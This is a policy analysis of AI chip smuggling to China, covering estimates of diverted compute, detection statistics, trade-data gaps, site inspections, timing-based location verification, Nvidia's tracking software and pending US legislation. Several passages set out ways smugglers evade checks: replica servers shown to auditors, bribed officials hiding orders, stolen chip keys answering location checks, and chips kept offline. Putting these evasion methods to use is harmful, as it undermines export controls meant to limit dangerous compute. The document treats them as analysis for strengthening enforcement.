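Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the hard part is running a research programme, and that political and bureaucratic weaknesses seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Some of the wider record supports him. Hymans (2013) writes in *The threat of nuclear proliferation* that every dedicated nuclear weapons project begun before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, but only three of the ten begun later did. If technology were the main obstacle, the later projects should have been easier. However, supplier countries also began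 tightening their export controls in the 1970s, so bad management may not explain all the failures.

The two sides partly agree. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, broadly sympathises with Kemp. He points out in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that Kemp does not want to abolish controls, and accepts that they force a state to spend time solving problems that a foreign supplier could have solved. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) adds that Kemp considers controls useful against more advanced centrifuges. The two sides still disagree about how long the delay lasts. Kemp is more convincing about industrial countries, and Albright about Iran and Libya.

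For now, Kemp's argument hardly applies to AI chips. The centrifuge he writes about has stayed much the same while more countries have become able to make it. AI chips keep improving, and very few companies can manufacture the best ones. A small team of engineers in an ordinary industrial country could not produce a competitive AI chip in 25 months, so nearly every state that wants many of these chips has to buy them.

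His argument could become relevant if the concern is a fixed level of AI capability. CNAS noted that a developer could in theory train an advanced model on fewer or older chips, at greater cost and over a longer time. If a dangerous model requires a certain amount of computing, chips that many countries can make may one day be enough, even though better ones exist. China is the closest to making such chips in sufficient quantity, and even a complete record of its foreign purchases would already omit the chips it makes at home.

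### Hubs and know-how

Alexander Montgomery disagrees with part of both positions. In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), he found that Iran, North Korea and Libya were unable to shorten their development times significantly, despite the help they received. They lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Purchased parts and stolen drawings did not give them this skill.

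Montgomery compared the nuclear and missile networks to a wheel, with countries such as Pakistan at the hub and their customers at the ends of the spokes. Because the customers depended on the hub for expertise, he thought the best way to break up a network was to put pressure on the hub. He recommended diplomatic and economic benefits together with credible threats and clear limits, rather than overthrowing governments.

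Events after 2004 partly support his view. Khan's arrest seems to have ended his group's sales of designs and complete plants, but the trade in parts continued. Iran had already learned enough to carry on by buying parts from other traders.

A chip smuggler has no comparable expertise to sell, because the servers come assembled and Chinese companies already employ engineers who know how to use them. New groups can therefore enter the business without help from an established one, and the defendants in the American cases appear to belong to several separate groups. Arresting one does not deprive the others of anything they need.

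Although many groups divert chips, a few may handle most of the volume. In Epoch AI's list of allegedly diverted or missing chips, Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power. If the list is representative, closing one or two large channels would do more to reduce diversion than arresting dozens of small traders. But the list may overrepresent large schemes, which are probably easier to notice, and Megaspeed denies breaking export rules.

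### Whether smuggled chips are usable at scale

Nvidia has argued that building data centres from smuggled products makes neither technical nor economic sense, because it provides service and support only for authorised ones. This is a version of Montgomery's point, since a buyer may have the hardware but lack the help needed to keep it running. Nvidia also has an interest in making this argument, because it wants customers to buy from authorised sellers and has reason to play down a trade that has led Congress to consider stricter rules for chipmakers.

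How much losing Nvidia's support matters depends on how often chips break. CNAS estimated that about 5 per cent of A100s fail each year in heavy use. It reached this rough figure by multiplying the failure rate in Nvidia's specification by about five, because chips in Titan, an older supercomputer, had failed about five times as often as specified. At 5 per cent, the owner of 10,000 smuggled chips would lose about 500 in the first year, which is expensive but manageable with spares. Titan's failure rate was about 28 per cent a year. If smuggled chips failed that often and nobody could repair them, Nvidia would have a much stronger case that its support matters.

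Chinese buyers have behaved as though smuggled chips are worth buying. According to Epoch AI, the *Financial Times* found that traders smuggled more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, and that one reseller handled almost $400 million of this. A buyer who pays double gets half as much computing power per dollar, which is about the same loss as using chips two years out of date. That may be an acceptable price for a company that cannot buy the latest chips legally.

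These sales do not prove that the chips work well in large groups. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is no more than 38 servers. That is plenty for running many existing models, but CNAS wrote in 2023 that training a frontier model took thousands or tens of thousands of chips. Some orders are larger. Epoch AI lists a $120 million order for 2,400 chips that a broker arranged for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so big that it triggered an inspection by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

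Nvidia's claim is therefore doubtful for small and medium-sized installations. It is harder to judge for the largest ones, because sales records do not show whether the buyer got thousands of servers to work together. A government might also accept the extra cost and lack of support, as Iran did with its smuggled pressure transducers.

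## Estimating how much illicit buying is seen

Suppose a government secretly wants 100,000 AI chips and buys them 27 servers at a time, the size of one order in the Earthmade case. With eight chips in each server, it has to place about 463 orders. If *p* is the chance that somebody notices any one order, and noticing one has no effect on noticing another, the chance that somebody notices at least one of *N* orders is

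1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The government could also place ten orders of 10,000 chips each, which are presumably easier to notice. Nobody has measured *p* for either kind of order, so the values in the table are only illustrations.

| Orders | Chance of noticing each order | Chance of noticing at least one | Average share of the chips noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 463 | 0.1% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 463 | 1% | 99% | 1% |
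| 10 | 5% | 40% | 5% |

Small chances of detection add up over hundreds of orders. Ten large orders, each with a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, are about as risky for the buyer as 463 small ones at 0.11 per cent, so even fairly weak checks on small orders can contribute a good deal. At 1 per cent per order, somebody will almost certainly notice at least one of the 463 orders, but the average number noticed is only four or five (last column).

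### One broker or one corrupt official

Real orders share brokers, banks, freight companies and staff, so they are not independent. When the FBI recovered Sihai Cheng's messages, it could trace a series of transducer deliveries to Iran. If discovering any order always led investigators to the entire purchase, a 1 per cent chance of discovery per order would expose 99 per cent of the chips on average, instead of 1 per cent.

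Links between orders can also protect the buyer, because one deception can hide many orders. The staff at MKS Shanghai hid years of diverted sales from auditors with one set of false books. Suppose there is an even chance that the buyer has bribed an official who hides every order, and that otherwise each order has a 2 per cent chance of being noticed. The average chance per order is still 1 per cent, but the chance that somebody notices at least one of the 463 orders falls from 99 per cent to 50 per cent, because extra orders add no risk if the official hides them all.

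The detection rate is the share of illicit purchases, by volume, that authorities or journalists eventually learn of. These examples suggest that it depends at least as much on the links between orders as on how carefully anyone checks each order.

### Noticing, proving and intercepting

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. That June, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report (Fortune, 2025). The reported activity was not proof of an offence, since US rules generally allowed companies in China to rent computing power abroad.

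In the Supermicro case, BIS put a hold on shipments to the pass-through company long before the indictment became public, according to Epoch AI. During that time, anyone counting public cases would have missed purchases that officials had already noticed.

Authorities can notice far more illicit purchases than they intercept. The seizure on the *BBC China* stopped only a small part of Libya's order, but investigators later learned about much of the rest. Learning of a purchase years later is enough for estimating how many chips China has, but it is too late to keep the chips from the buyer.

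### Epoch AI's list of known cases

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips were diverted or had gone missing. The list has 12 entries, ranging from six chips handled by a college student to about 80,000 in the Supermicro case, and leaves out attempts known to have failed. It totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second figure is higher because many of the chips are Nvidia B200s, each with about 2.5 times the computing performance of an H100. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, so most of the total comes from two contested allegations.

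Epoch AI then discounts the figures on the list. The share of Supermicro's servers that reached China is uncertain, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, it counts between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips. It also assumes the reports are about 80 per cent accurate overall, with a 90 per cent interval of 61 to 94 per cent.

To account for unreported smuggling, Epoch AI divides the result by an assumed detection rate, with a median of about 25 per cent. The main text gives the rate's 90 per cent interval as 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives it as 10 to 60 per cent.

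Epoch AI combines these ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity. The simulation has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. A simple calculation with middle values comes fairly close to that median. Three-quarters of Supermicro's figure, half of Megaspeed's and all of the others add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. At 80 per cent accuracy this becomes 153,000, and dividing by 25 per cent gives 612,000.

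The same calculation gives 1.5 million with a detection rate of 10 per cent and 190,000 with a rate of 80 per cent. Varying the detection rate alone can therefore produce nearly the whole published interval. The low figure would be 255,000 with the footnote's limit of 60 per cent.

### Where the 25 per cent comes from

Epoch AI based the detection rate partly on evidence that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It chose a higher rate than those for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier sales.

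The comparison with tax evasion is rather loose. A tax authority already has a return from most taxpayers and can demand the records behind it. According to Grunewald and Fist's CNAS working paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China. These differences suggest a rate below 25 per cent, but sellers in China advertise smuggled chips online, which may make smuggling easier to detect than tax evasion.

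The method also handles large cases poorly. Without Supermicro, the middle values give about 270,000 H100-equivalents instead of 612,000. The indictment only revealed servers that had already been shipped, so either the lower estimate would have been badly wrong or the detection rate should have gone up when the case came out. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, had the same problem. Its median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents because of the Supermicro news alone.

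Comparing the smuggled chips found by reporters with those found by prosecutors might give a better figure. Biologists estimate an animal population in a similar way, by marking some animals and checking how many of a later catch carry the mark. The *Financial Times* report on $1 billion worth of smuggled chips covered about 44,000 H100-equivalents. If half of them had come through the Supermicro scheme, this would suggest that prosecutors had found about half of the trade in those months. But Epoch AI could not tell how many did. The newspaper often mentioned Supermicro servers, but other smugglers sell those too. Even a good count of the overlap would probably make the detection rate look too high, because reporters and prosecutors both find large schemes more easily than small ones.

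### The estimate from sellers in China

Epoch AI made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. A smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer, so the two totals should roughly agree. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, it widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because it had fewer reports, and allowed for larger sales during the months when the United States restricted the H20. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so it assumed that these sellers handle about 82 per cent of the trade. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

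Epoch AI then averaged the random draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the one based on known cases, and published a median of 660,000 with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the sellers' figure, even though that figure had less weight, because both simulations include some very high results that pull the averages up.

The combined interval starts at 290,000, although the separate ones start at 180,000 and 230,000, because it averages draws from the two simulations and a very low draw in one is usually paired with a higher draw in the other. This is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. The estimates do share little evidence, since the five cases that appear in both make up only about 3 per cent of the H100-equivalents on the list. But the same analysts had to guess the most important input of each and could have guessed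 too high both times, so the combined interval should probably start a little lower.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Epoch AI took its figures for sellers in 2024 from Grunewald and Fist, who estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China that year, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. In October 2023, their median forecast for 2024 was 12,500.

Grunewald and Fist had some evidence for their number of sellers. Their online search found about 70, about as many as the *Wall Street Journal* had found, and they allowed for half or double that number. Their figure for sales per seller is mostly a guess. News reports implied an average of about 200 chips a year per seller, and 70 sellers at that rate would have sold only 14,000. But other reports described single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, so they let average sales per seller range from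 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 1,560 chips a year. At that rate, 75 sellers would handle about 118,000 chips, which is most of the final estimate.

Grunewald and Fist also looked at 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces. The stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but they call this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several sellers may advertise the same servers, and some may not have any.

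Grunewald and Fist also considered a route in which real cloud companies in Southeast Asia order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert between 40 and 99 per cent of them. They guessed that there might be one to ten such companies, and gave a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were using this route alongside small resellers in 2024. If the allegations are right, the two largest entries on Epoch AI's list look much more like these large buyers than like small resellers, so the route may have mattered more than Grunewald and Fist expected, at least by 2025.

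The table gives the three sets of estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI compares them.

| Period | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses Grunewald and Fist | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

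ChinaTalk's total includes 140,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 because ChinaTalk counted every chip in the CNAS estimate as one H100. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents, since about a third of those chips would have been older A100s.

The estimates are close partly because they share data, which makes their agreement less reassuring. ChinaTalk added its own figure for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's estimate relies largely on the same sellers as the CNAS estimate.

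ChinaTalk also estimated all the computing power available to China, including rented capacity abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague checked this independently from the demand side and got almost the same number. But the totals would still roughly agree even if the smuggling figure were quite wrong, because smuggled chips make up less than a sixth of the total and the estimate for rented capacity alone ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

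### Malaysia's missing exports

Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on brokers talking to reporters. A shipment between two countries should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled through Malaysia.

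Smugglers have a reason to misdescribe servers leaving Malaysia, but less reason to do so in China, where selling the chips is legal. At the price in the Earthmade case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 91,000 chips, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the two years.

The gap between the two countries' records may also have an innocent explanation. Customs services usually record imports by country of origin and exports by destination. If a Malaysian factory sells a server through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. One country may classify the goods as servers and the other as computer parts, and Malaysia may leave out goods that only pass through a free-trade zone. Import values also tend to include freight and insurance, though this would normally explain a difference of only a few per cent. Besides, many servers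 contain no controlled chips. If the records showed a similar gap for ordinary laptops, or for servers before the controls of October 2022, an innocent explanation would be more likely.

The gap is not an upper limit either, because servers that smugglers also misdescribe on arrival, or send through another country, might not appear in it.

Figures for what enters Malaysia are even harder to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of these computers probably went into Malaysian data centres, and others were probably passed on to China. Buyers were also rushing to order before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

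### Searches of individual shipments

Some customs records describe individual shipments and name the sender or receiver, so investigators can use them to identify particular companies. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. A similar search by the investigative group AEOW/INPACT (2025) found six shipments worth $642,060. For comparison, prosecutors in the Supermicro case say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks.

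C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly. For example, a search for Nvidia chips would miss the Gatekeeper shipments if the customs records repeated the false description of them as generic computer parts.

Restricted chips can also be hard to find in the buyers' own records. C4ADS found at least 56 of them in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026, inside much larger contracts. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a Shanghai Maritime University tender for the remote control of a container terminal. The tender included two A800s and ten gaming cards.

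The same organisation had more success with Pakistan's nuclear programme. Margolin (2020), in *Trick of the Trade*, started with 55 Pakistani companies known to have bought for nuclear facilities outside safeguards. Margolin used more than 4 million shipment records to find 955 foreign companies that had supplied them, 33 of which had supplied at least two of the 55. Margolin then looked at the 33 suppliers' other customers in Pakistan and picked out 46 that were on neither the American nor the Japanese control list but behaved much like the known buyers. These suppliers often sold goods such as frequency inverters, which Khan's buyers had sought in Britain some forty years earlier.

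These 46 companies may have done nothing illegal. The records did not include export licences, so Margolin could rarely tell whether a sale had broken the law. The descriptions of goods were also too vague to match against a control list. Goods smuggled past customs do not appear in such records, and corrupt officials can falsify the entries. Margolin also had to start from known buyers, and warns that an unknown programme would probably be much harder to detect.

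This method would be harder to use for chips. A foreign company that supplies several Pakistani nuclear buyers is suspicious, but a large distributor of Nvidia servers will have customers of every kind. Some front companies are also new, as ALX was, and have no trading history to compare. Freight companies that handle servers for several suspicious buyers might be a better place to start.

Starks's doctoral dissertation, *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways* (2024), used enforcement records instead of customs data. It identified 1,397 item-and-route combinations in the 816 documents BIS had published on export violation cases since 2007. About 70 per cent went directly from the United States to the final country, and fewer than 3 per cent passed through two other countries. The United Arab Emirates was the most common intermediate stop.

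Most smugglers may have shipped directly, or investigators may have caught direct shippers more often. The documents don't show which explanation is right. Only 72 of the 1,397 observations involved software or technical information rather than physical goods. Such transfers, like Iraq's purchase of centrifuge drawings in Vienna, may be rare, but they are also hard to detect.

In one of Starks's statistical models, countries that belonged to more export control groups were more likely to receive illegal dual-use exports, but another model showed no effect. Smugglers might prefer such countries, or the countries' authorities might be better at helping American investigators. Starks calls this a "hidden population" problem, because nobody knows how many illegal exports are missing from the data or why. Customs statistics cannot easily fill the gap, since their product codes match control lists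 only loosely and some countries do not report all their trade.

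## Checks by chip sellers and export authorities

A seller usually learns of an illicit order before any official does, and is often the only outsider who can question the buyer. Most proposals for catching more smuggled chips would therefore have sellers examine their customers more closely or check on the goods after delivery. Nearly all of these measures have a nuclear precedent. The exception is location verification, which was not possible with goods such as vacuum pumps.

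### Leybold and the reporting of suspicious inquiries

Leybold, a German vacuum company that had equipped several secret weapons programmes, changed its policy in the early 1990s after its sales to Iraq embarrassed it. It decided to refuse orders that might help a nuclear weapons programme, even where German law allowed the sale, and to tell the government about suspicious inquiries. Albright has described the company as a model for others.

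Reporting matters because a buyer who is refused can go to another supplier. After MKS's Shanghai office refused to deal with Sihai Cheng, he got MKS transducers through the office's own agent. A report to the American government could have identified him before the first delivery, but the office's sales manager was running a diversion scheme himself and had good reason to avoid official attention.

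Chip sellers turn buyers away too. Nvidia says one group of alleged smugglers failed its checks several times. The Chip Security Act, the chip-tracking bill before Congress, would require reports of credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. An inquiry that a seller refused might not count, since nobody has diverted anything yet, so the bill might not require the kind of report that made Leybold useful.

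BIS guidance already tells exporters to check whether a customer was in business before October 2022, where its money comes from and who ultimately owns it, according to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai. A seller that also applied these checks to its American customers would have had doubts about ALX Solutions, which opened just after the first chip controls, and about Hao Global, which paid with money from China.

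A richer buyer could pass a seller's checks by buying an established company, as Iraq did with Matrix Churchill. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. TSMC makes chips from its customers' designs, as SCOPE made casings from Urs Tinner's drawings, and those designs gave it technical clues about the buyer that a seller of finished servers never gets.

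### The incentive to sell

Sellers lose money when they refuse an order, and Matrix Churchill's directors lied to the licensing office rather than refuse one. Nvidia is further removed from smugglers, because much of its hardware passes through server builders and distributors first. It still earns money on every diverted chip, and for a long time it played down the problem.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a trip to Taiwan that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. As late as October 2026, the company called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to the Argentine outlet Infobae. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He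 placed the diversion far down the supply chain, with "our customer's customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

The hearing also showed that a seller's leaders may give little weight to its checks. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, but Huang said he learned of this only later. He also confirmed an affair with a Megaspeed executive from late 2024 to early 2026. American intelligence officials suspect her of working for Beijing, but Huang said he had not believed she was a spy, and maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted hardware. After Teter testified to two House committees, Brian Mast, who chairs one of them, said Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate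 committee* (2026).

Nvidia announced the new post of chief compliance officer on 30 November, the day before Huang was due to face House members. The officer will report to Huang and the board, though Nvidia had first planned for the officer to report through a board committee, according to Singh's *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers*. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, expected the role to be "more ceremonial than substantive". Leybold also reformed under public pressure, so the bad publicity behind Nvidia's promises does not make them empty. But a compliance officer who answers partly to the chief executive will find it harder to refuse a customer the chief executive wants to keep.

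### Visits to the buyer's site

To catch replicas like those allegedly shown to Supermicro's auditors, an inspector could pick servers at random from the seller's delivery list and ask to see those particular machines running.

An inspector needs to test only a few servers if many are missing. If half of those on the list are replicas, a random test of five has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one replica. If only 5 per cent are missing, the inspector needs to test about 45 for a 90 per cent chance of finding a gap. If all of the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed had really gone, five chips picked at random from the import records would have had about a 90 per cent chance of including one of them.

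Reading serial numbers from stickers adds little, since anyone with a hair dryer can loosen a sticker and move it. Reading the identifier from the chip itself is better and can also help after a diversion. Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and the server builder Gigabyte then confirmed shipping them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Malaysia's trade minister has since urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips. Without the names, his officials can't easily tell which deliveries to watch.

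A live computing test would be the hardest part to fake. The inspector would bring a calculation that a server can finish in time only if it contains the right number of working chips, and each chip would sign its answer with a secret key stored inside it. Borrowed servers could complete the calculation, but their signatures would not match. Much like dust sampling at Natanz, the test checks a physical property that is hard to counterfeit.

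The owner must also have too little warning to bring the real machines back. In June 1991 inspectors reached an Iraqi site just as lorries were leaving with the equipment they had come to see. The Chip Security Act, as a House committee passed it in March 2026, mentions only "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating goods. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Supermicro allegations support the point, because the brokers allegedly prepared the replicas for an inspection they knew was coming.

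Checking by video call costs less than flying to Malaysia. But the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a call is easier to stage, possibly with synthetic video.

An owner can also refuse an inspection. Huang testified that Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when it would not let Nvidia's staff inspect servers still in their original boxes, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Admits Chip Smuggling Amid Senate Security Grilling* (2026). A few weeks before the hearing, he had said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The statements could both be true, because a server in a box has not been deployed. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing and may have had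 an innocent reason to keep the boxes closed. A seller could write a right to open boxed servers into its contracts.

### Timing a chip's replies

Location verification by timing relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds can be at most

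150 × *t* kilometres

away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than this, and the chip needs some time to sign, so the true distance is normally well below the limit.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore receives its reply in 3 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 450 kilometres of Singapore. A reply from Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, would take at least 13 milliseconds because Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres away. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so checking a chip there would require a landmark server very close by and a reply in about a millisecond.

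A quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one shows very little, because the chip might be in China or the network might be busy. The owner can add delay but can't remove it, which is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as harder to falsify than satellite positioning. It is much less precise than GPS, but an export official mostly needs to know which country a chip is in.

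The weak point is the key, which someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract, according to Tee and Happel in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A smuggler could then send the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer with the stolen key, the digital equivalent of moving a serial-number sticker. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by features of its hardware instead, and they re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. Extracting keys also takes skill and must be repeated for each chip, so the difficulty would probably deter a small trader more than a government.

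A simpler way to evade the check is to keep the chips offline. An offline chip can't reply, and there are many innocent reasons for a missing reply, such as a broken server or an unfinished data centre. IAPS notes that timing provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, where the Supermicro replicas stood. If the real servers had been due to report, missing replies from 2,107 machines at one address would have been a good reason to visit, but the owner could have said that they were waiting for a data centre. A deadline for the first reply would limit this excuse. IAPS suggests using timing as the first check and sending people, or asking for video, when something looks wrong.

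Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. A server in Johor would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it.

### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's version of the technology is called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on their servers that sends data about the chips to a service run by Nvidia (Nvidia, 2026). The company presents it mainly as a way to monitor heat, power and faults, but it can also estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned the location feature first for its Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support older ones, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Most of the chips named in American prosecutions so far, such as the A100 and H100, are older than Blackwell.

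The program was at first optional. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it would do little against smuggling because an operator could decline to install it. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began to require it of companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official cloud partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Under the announcement of 30 November, neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States must also use the program to support audits by BIS. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

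Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at that point. Even if all of them were B200s, that would be about 1 per cent of the world's computing stock at the end of 2025. The requirement also leaves out resellers and small front companies, which appear in most of the prosecutions. The requirement seems to have been written for companies like Megaspeed, a neocloud. Nvidia has not said what will happen to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

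The Chip Security Act would replace Nvidia's choice with a legal duty. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. In June, House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment that would have officials compare possible security mechanisms and their costs. According to Eastland, on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval leaders needed to put the bill in the final defence package. The bill was still not law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

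The March text gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce can choose among several kinds, including site inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chip. Some are much easier to evade than others. A company's statement is close to the old end-user statement, which the head of Sharif University signed for the Physics Research Center. According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Infobae, signals from the chip are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest option.

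The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. "Infeasible" is hard to defend, since Nvidia now requires some customers to use such a tool. "Untested" is a fairer objection because no one has yet shown how well the method works against a smuggler who is trying to defeat it.

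Huang cited the new requirement at the Senate hearing but said that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He is partly right, because Nvidia cannot see customs and payment records, but only Nvidia could have made its chips report their location from the start.

### Informants and undercover sales

Informants exposed much of the nuclear trade, but Daniel Geiges, the engineer in South Africa, kept quiet, partly for fear of losing his pension.

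In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a bill aimed at people in his position, and sent it to the House. An informant whose original information leads to a successful case would receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also protect informants' identities, forbid employers to punish them and give BIS 60 days to open an investigation into a credible report. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, recently settled an export case for $252 million. A reward in a case that size would be between $25 million and $76 million, which would more than make up for a lost pension.

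The reward depends on the fine, though, so it attracts informants only when the culprit can pay. Hao Global had almost no assets, and someone who reported a company like it might get very little. An American ban on dismissing informants would also do little to help a warehouse worker in Malaysia. The programme should therefore work best against established companies, where a large scheme, such as building thousands of replica servers, is hard to hide from all the accountants, engineers and shipping staff it needs.

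In an undercover sale, an agent poses as a supplier or works through a real one. British and American customs officers used this method against Euromac, and the police reportedly caught Qiang Hu in a sting. Jerold Kowalsky of CSI could ask who would use the capacitors because his company was making them to order. A seller of standard servers has fewer natural questions to ask, but can still ask about power supply, cooling and installation, which a buyer who wants thousands of servers should be able to answer. Undercover work is also suited to investigating small brokers, because they have to deal with strangers. But each operation takes months of an agent's time, and the one against Euromac lasted about a year and a half.

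### Bank reports

American banks have to report suspicious payments to the Treasury. In several chip cases, including ALX's, the money did not come from the country where the goods were supposedly going. A bank can spot this without recognising an AI chip, but only if it knows where the goods are going, and usually only the exporter and customs have that information. Matching export declarations against payment records would be cheap once the agencies shared them.

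Earthmade's payments came from shipping companies in Malaysia. They would have passed this test but failed a second one that asked whether the payer was likely to run servers. Neither test helps if the bank is complicit, as BNL's Atlanta branch was. Nor do they help if a state uses a bank it controls or settles a debt in oil.

### The money and staff of the export authority

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is mainly responsible for following up each report, silent chip and odd payment. Its head of enforcement, David Peters, told a House hearing in February 2026 that it had about $191 million in funding, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. The servers that Supermicro allegedly sold to a single pass-through company were worth 13 times as much. Peters added that BIS had collected about $278 million in penalties,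 forfeitures and restitution in the 2025 fiscal year, more than it cost to run.

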